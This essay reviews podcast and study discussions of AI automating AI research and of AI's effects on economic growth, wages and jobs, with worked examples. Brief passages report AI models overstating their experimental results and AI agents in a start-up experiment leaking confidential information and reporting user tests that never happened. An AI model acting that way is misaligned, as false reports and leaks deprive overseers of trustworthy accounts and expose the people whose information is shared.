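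Some of his numbers were imprecise. He imagined Google paying for its chief executive to think about strategy for millions of years, and suggested a billion dollars for a million hours, which is only about 114 years. At that price, $1,000 an hour, a million years would cost almost $9 trillion, so thinking on that scale would need to become far cheaper before any company bought it.

Patel expected AI firms to need time, probably many years, to learn how to run larger organisations, as people have over thousands of years. This was his answer to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect extreme danger almost as soon as human-level AI exists. But it fits poorly with the rest of his account. If AI firms can try thousands of arrangements at once and copy the ones that work, they should learn to organise much faster than people did. Anything that depends on customers, factories or courts would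 still take time.

### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

All of this depends on AI being able to take over AI research. Karnofsky thinks this is the best ability to track because measuring it takes almost no extra effort. To find out how well AI can design robots, somebody would have to organise a large project and give the AI every possible help. AI companies already do this every day with their own research. In July 2025, he thought that even a well-organised team of AIs fell short of a good human research team.

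By November 2026, when Robert Wright appeared on Clearer Thinking, companies reported that models wrote nearly all their code and proposed some of the experiments. One of the episode's main questions was how close this brings us to recursive self-improvement. Wright has followed the field for a long time. He interviewed the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in 1983, according to Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*.

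In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact number is somewhat doubtful, but the rise is too large to be mostly a rating error.

Even so, 26 percent is a long way from an explosion. If AI did a share s of the work instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, research could speed up by at most

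1 / (1 − s)

With s at 0.26, the limit is about 1.35 times. If "several years" of progress means four, Karnofsky's scenario needs research to go 4 to 8 times as fast, so AI would have to do at least 75 to 88 percent of the work. The limit isn't strict, since AI can also run useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But the slowest remaining human task still matters a lot, because raising AI's share of the work from 90 to 99 percent would raise the limit from 10 times to 100.

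*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also bears on the compute objection, because it tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a fixed coding program ran them. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. A company with such a researcher could get the same results from less than half the chips, which is the kind of saving Karnofsky expected.

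Models performed much worse when Epoch AI asked them for something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method, so their scores don't show that they could have invented it.

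The two studies are compatible because choosing the next experiment well on a set task is a different skill from finding an idea that changes how everyone trains models. An AI could be better than experts at the first and still depend on people for the second. That would speed up research considerably without fully automating it.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of Epoch AI, have a broader reason for expecting a longer wait. In Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), they discuss the full automation of remote work, a higher bar than automating AI research alone. They prefer to count the core abilities that AI still lacks and ask how long each might take. They reject the common habit of predicting 2027 or 2030 from fast progress, because no trend line leads to full automation. The nearest candidate is the share of the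 economy that AI has automated, which is so small that extending the trend would give a wait of centuries, and they don't believe that either.

Anthropic's estimate starts the kind of trend they said was missing, but it covers only one company, one type of work and six months. The remaining 74 percent may also be harder than the first 26. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that inventing a new training method was one of the missing abilities in October 2026.

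## What would AI do to growth, wages and jobs?

Anton Korinek, an economist who appeared on Clearer Thinking in April 2026, expects AI to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and in some ways more. Before the Industrial Revolution, most people worked the land, and land limited how much they could produce. Afterwards they worked with machines, and labour became the limit. Workers now receive about two-thirds of what the economy produces, and the owners of capital receive the rest. Economists count software and robots as capital, so if AI can do what workers do, much of the workers' share could go to the owners of capital.

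### How output could rise while wages fall

A production function is a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. A standard one that fits Korinek's two-thirds is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Doubling the capital raises output by 26 percent, while doubling the labour raises it by 59 percent. Firms can build machines quickly, but they can't double the number of workers, which is why Korinek so often hears business people say they would produce more if only they could find the staff. If an AI system can do a whole job, however, it adds to L, and firms can then buy labour in the same way that they buy machines.

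This example uses invented numbers to show the mechanism Korinek describes. An economy has 100 workers and 100 units of capital, and produces 100 units of output. AI then makes each worker eight times as productive but still needs a person in charge, as a tractor does. The economy now has the equivalent of 800 workers, output rises to 400, and wages quadruple. Later the AI no longer needs the person, and firms add 700 machine workers, each as good as a human worker with AI. Output quadruples again, but wages halve because eight times as many workers now share the same buildings and equipment.

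| Stage | Output | Wage per person (start = 1) | Human workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1 | 67% |
| AI helps the 100 workers | 400 | 4 | 67% |
| Firms add 700 machine workers | 1,600 | 2 | 8% |
| Firms have 6,300 machine workers | 6,400 | 1 | 1% |

With 700 machine workers, people still earn twice what they did before AI, although their share of income has collapsed. With more than 6,300, wages fall below their pre-AI level. The example makes the early stage look better than it would be because it ignores what firms pay for the AI. It also holds other capital fixed. If firms added buildings and equipment as fast as they added machine workers, wages would stay at 4. So wages depend a good deal on how much faster companies can copy software than build everything the software needs to work with.

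Korinek's own examples are more extreme. If a person had to approve everything the machines made, that approval would become incredibly valuable, because the output would be worthless without it. At the other extreme, he imagines a robot radiologist that does every part of the job perfectly. Human radiologists would lose the value of almost 20 years of education, and many would move into general practice, pushing down the pay of family doctors even though AI had not changed their work.

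He thinks the labour share is almost certain to fall, but he doesn't know whether wages will rise or fall. He would be happy if people were five times wealthier in 20 years, even with labour earning a smaller share. If the labour share halved, output per worker would have to rise tenfold for wages to rise fivefold. That would take growth of about 12 percent a year for 20 years. Korinek says the United States has essentially never grown by even 10 percent, except briefly when recovering from a recession.

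Garrison Lovely is gloomier. On Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, he described artificial general intelligence as a machine that produces labour, and predicted that output would soar and "wages crater", though he added that it wouldn't be quite that simple. His interviewer, Patrick McKenzie, wasn't sure that the machine produces labour but agreed that it produces cognition. The distinction matters because Korinek estimates that most jobs involve at least some physical work. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book, he takes this as an open statement of the aim to do away with human labour.

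### How much faster could the economy grow?

Korinek explained on Clearer Thinking that economists arrive at low estimates of AI's effect on growth by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the saving on each task. Daron Acemoglu forecasts 0.07 percent of extra growth a year for ten years, or about 0.7 percent in total.

It isn't hard to get a number like that. Suppose purely cognitive work is 15 percent of the economy, and AI takes over a quarter of it at a saving of 20 percent. The total saving is

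0.15 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percent

But Korinek also cites a consultant's study that costs $100,000 today and might cost $5,000 with AI, a saving of 95 percent. If AI took over all purely cognitive work at that discount, the economy would save 14 percent of its costs and could produce about 17 percent more from the same resources. The method is sound, but the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about how far AI will get. Korinek objects that Acemoglu judged AI by what it could do almost two years earlier and gave too little weight to how fast it was improving. Korinek does concede to the sceptics that the side projects Greenberg had finished with Claude might never have been done without it, so they may not be worth much to the economy.

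Shortly after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Korinek and his co-authors predicted 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade, which would make the economy 16 percent larger than otherwise. They expected part of the gain to come from AI doing existing work and part from people using it to innovate faster. He now thinks annual growth could reach double digits. At 10 percent a year, an economy doubles in just over seven years. He expects growth to speed up because several processes would reinforce one another. Machine workers could build more machine workers and do research that gets more output from the same resources. Better software would help write still better software and design chips that run more of it.

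Software is the closest to improving itself in this way, but automating software alone would bring a slower takeoff. The highest growth rates would also require robots to take over much of physical production. Korinek called some sort of takeoff within a couple of years "quite likely". He was relatively certain that very fast growth would come, but couldn't say whether it would take three years or ten. He made these predictions before his new model had produced its final numbers.

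He thinks the best argument against him is that extra intelligence may bring diminishing benefits at increasing cost. A system far smarter than any person might solve some problems only a little better. Neither he nor Greenberg finds this intuitive, since Einstein alone advanced physics so much. But Greenberg pointed out that many species have stayed at about the same level of intelligence for millions of years, which presumably wouldn't have happened if being smarter were always an advantage. Evolution is weak evidence about AI, though, because animals can't use extra intelligence to design chips.

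Money could also run out before AI can improve itself. Korinek says the resources used to train the top systems have tripled every year for about 15 years. An expense that began at 0.1 percent of the economy and tripled every year would equal the whole economy in a little over six years. If AI can improve itself before financing becomes too hard, he expects the takeoff to follow. Otherwise, human-level AI could take quite a few years longer, although in April he thought this unlikely.

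### What GDP leaves out, and what governments could do

All these forecasts concern gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. GDP doesn't measure who gets them. It also rises when more crime leads firms to hire more security guards, though nobody is better off than before the crime. AI adds benefits and harms that GDP misses. Korinek described asking a chatbot about a strange pain at 11 at night. The answer was worth hundreds of dollars to him, but GDP counts only his $20 monthly subscription, and it falls if he skips a visit to the doctor. Greenberg worried that a government could use AI to read every citizen's messages and score their loyalty, a harm GDP would also miss. Korinek expects the uncounted benefits and harms both to be huge and doesn't claim to know which will be larger.

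A recession could come before the gains. Today's economy mostly makes things for ordinary people, and it couldn't switch overnight to making what a few multi-trillionaires want. If white-collar workers lost their jobs and cut their spending before AI had made much else cheaper, firms would have goods they couldn't sell. Korinek thinks this is a real concern but says nobody knows whether the job losses or the gains would come first. When machines replaced hand weavers, their families took more than a generation to find better-paid work, whereas the computer boom of the 1990s changed many jobs a little at a time and caused much less pain. Korinek hopes for something like the 1990s but has no confidence in any estimate of job losses.

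Korinek's main remedy is to change what governments tax. Most tax falls on labour. In the illustration above, a 30 percent tax on wages brings in 20 percent of national income before AI but only 2.5 percent once firms have 700 machine workers. He would shift taxes first towards consumption, and then towards capital if labour became a very small part of the economy. He offered few details on the show and no plan for getting the money to people who had lost their wages.

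### Radiologists and entrepreneurs

Danny Hernandez had approached the question from the level of a single job. In August 2023 he told Clearer Thinking that AI would usually amplify workers at first, and that employers would then hire more or fewer of them depending on how much more of their work people wanted. Economists call this the elasticity of demand. If workers become g times as productive and the price of their work falls by the same factor, the number of jobs is multiplied by

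g^(e − 1)

where e is the elasticity. Suppose productivity doubles. With e at 0.5, employment falls by 29 percent, but with e at 1.5 it rises by 41 percent.

Hernandez put radiologists in the low group. He said that if there were a hundred times as many, most would have nothing to do, because people mostly want scans when something is wrong. By contrast, he thought there would be demand in the United States for ten times as many entrepreneurs at current pay. The contrast is useful, but his view of entrepreneurs seems optimistic, since many of the new ones would compete for the same customers and investors.

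Greenberg objected that people had long been predicting the automation of radiology, and that the technology for at least parts of it was already old. He wondered whether there were hidden barriers. Hernandez answered that regulation, liability and inertia kept radiologists in their jobs, and that anyone rebuilding the system from scratch would employ far fewer. He thought AI already read scans pretty well and might make a radiologist five or ten times as efficient. He wouldn't have advised anyone to start training for the job.

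Greenberg's doubts have held up better so far. On Clearer Thinking in April 2026, Korinek recalled that Geoffrey Hinton had said about a decade earlier that we should stop training radiologists, and he added that "we still very much need them". He thinks regulation is only part of the reason, because many patients want to talk to a person and part of a professional's job is to take responsibility. Greenberg suggested that AI could even increase demand for doctors. If it raised the accuracy of a doctor's diagnoses from 80 to 99 percent, an appointment would be worth more. Korinek agreed that this was plausible for some services, though nobody would have check-ups every six months instead of every year just because they had improved. Hernandez may still be right eventually, but a student who took his advice in 2023 would have turned down a profession that was still in demand three years later.

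Reid Hoffman applied similar reasoning to the departments of a company. In June 2023 he told Clearer Thinking that a firm whose salespeople became ten times as productive wouldn't want fewer of them, and that marketing would keep its budget because rivals would still be competing for the same customers. He did expect cuts in customer service, because a firm that could employ one person there instead of ten would do so. He expected AI to amplify well-paid professional work before robots waited tables, and thought fears about unemployment were greatly overstated. Greenberg pointed out that workers can lose out even if a company's budget doesn't change, for example if a factory replaces many low-paid workers with a few expensive robot technicians. Hoffman agreed that there would be redistribution but said AI could also help people retrain and find work. Korinek likewise expects cuts in customer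 service, and says a company might need 90 percent fewer call centre agents if AI handles the easy calls and passes the rest to a person.

Evan Ratliff and Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher, began building a start-up staffed by AI agents in mid-2025, and Ratliff described the results on Clearer Thinking in February 2026. The agents did nothing until an email, message or calendar alert triggered them. Once they started talking, they could keep triggering one another until their platform credits ran out, so Ratliff had to write rules for when to stop. The chief executive, an agent called Kyle Law, could find investors interested in AI and send each a tailored pitch in about 15 minutes. The agents also wrote all the code for an app that thousands of people use. But they went off course when anything unusual happened, gave confidential information to strangers, and reported user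 tests that had never taken place. Work that needed continuing judgement, such as choosing which product suggestions to pursue, took Ratliff more time than doing it himself. This is one experiment with technology that he already expected to be obsolete soon, but it shows that an agent can do some tasks very well and still do a whole job badly.

### Jobs, productivity and investment in 2026

The most worrying evidence on jobs concerns young people. According to Lovely's Jacobin article *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), Stanford economists found in payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent in just over a year. We would expect such a drop if firms were giving junior tasks to AI.

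A fall in young workers' employment is also what we would expect if AI were making senior staff so productive that firms needed fewer juniors. In that case AI would complement experienced workers and substitute for beginners in the same office. The fall also doesn't show whether the young people found better work elsewhere, as Korinek hopes displaced call-centre staff will, or whether firms would have cut back anyway. A speaker on a Carnegie Endowment podcast noted that even Sam Altman accuses many companies of "AI washing", which means blaming AI for layoffs they wanted to make for other reasons. A headcount for one age group can't separate these explanations, but comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would help, especially if the data also covered wages and older workers.

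Productivity figures are no clearer. Korinek told Clearer Thinking that many companies say they have adopted AI, but their productivity and profits don't show that they are using it well. Firms outside the technology industry told him they were still working out what to use it for and how to reorganise around it. This could mean that AI is less useful than it looks, or only that adoption is at an early stage. He said the computer revolution had been under way since the 1980s but showed up in productivity statistics only in the 1990s. He expects AI to take a while too, though perhaps less time than computers did. A shortage of skilled staff usually slows the adoption of a technology, and AI could supply some of the skill itself.

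Investors have to decide before that question is settled. In April 2026 Korinek said that AI systems were not yet paying for themselves and that their developers were expected to lose money for some years, so everything depended on keeping investors convinced. Lovely's episode of Clearer Thinking discusses whether AI could be both a very powerful technology and a financial bubble. It could be both. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre whose services are worth $20 billion to customers, but competition lets it charge only $6 billion. The data centre has created twice as much value as it cost, but its investors have lost $4 billion. AI could survive a crash in AI shares, as the internet survived the crash of its own bubble.

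How far a crash would spread depends on who has lent to or invested in whom. The episode also raises the issue of money moving between AI companies, chipmakers and data centres. If a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips, and that company fails, the chipmaker can lose both its investment and a customer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit*, hosts Sebastian Mallaby and Rebecca Patterson see the danger as an OpenAI bubble rather than a broad AI one. That would be easier to contain, provided OpenAI's suppliers could find other customers. In either case, losses at AI companies are poor evidence about the technology, because a developer can lose money if its product is useless or if it is so useful that several rivals sell it cheaply.
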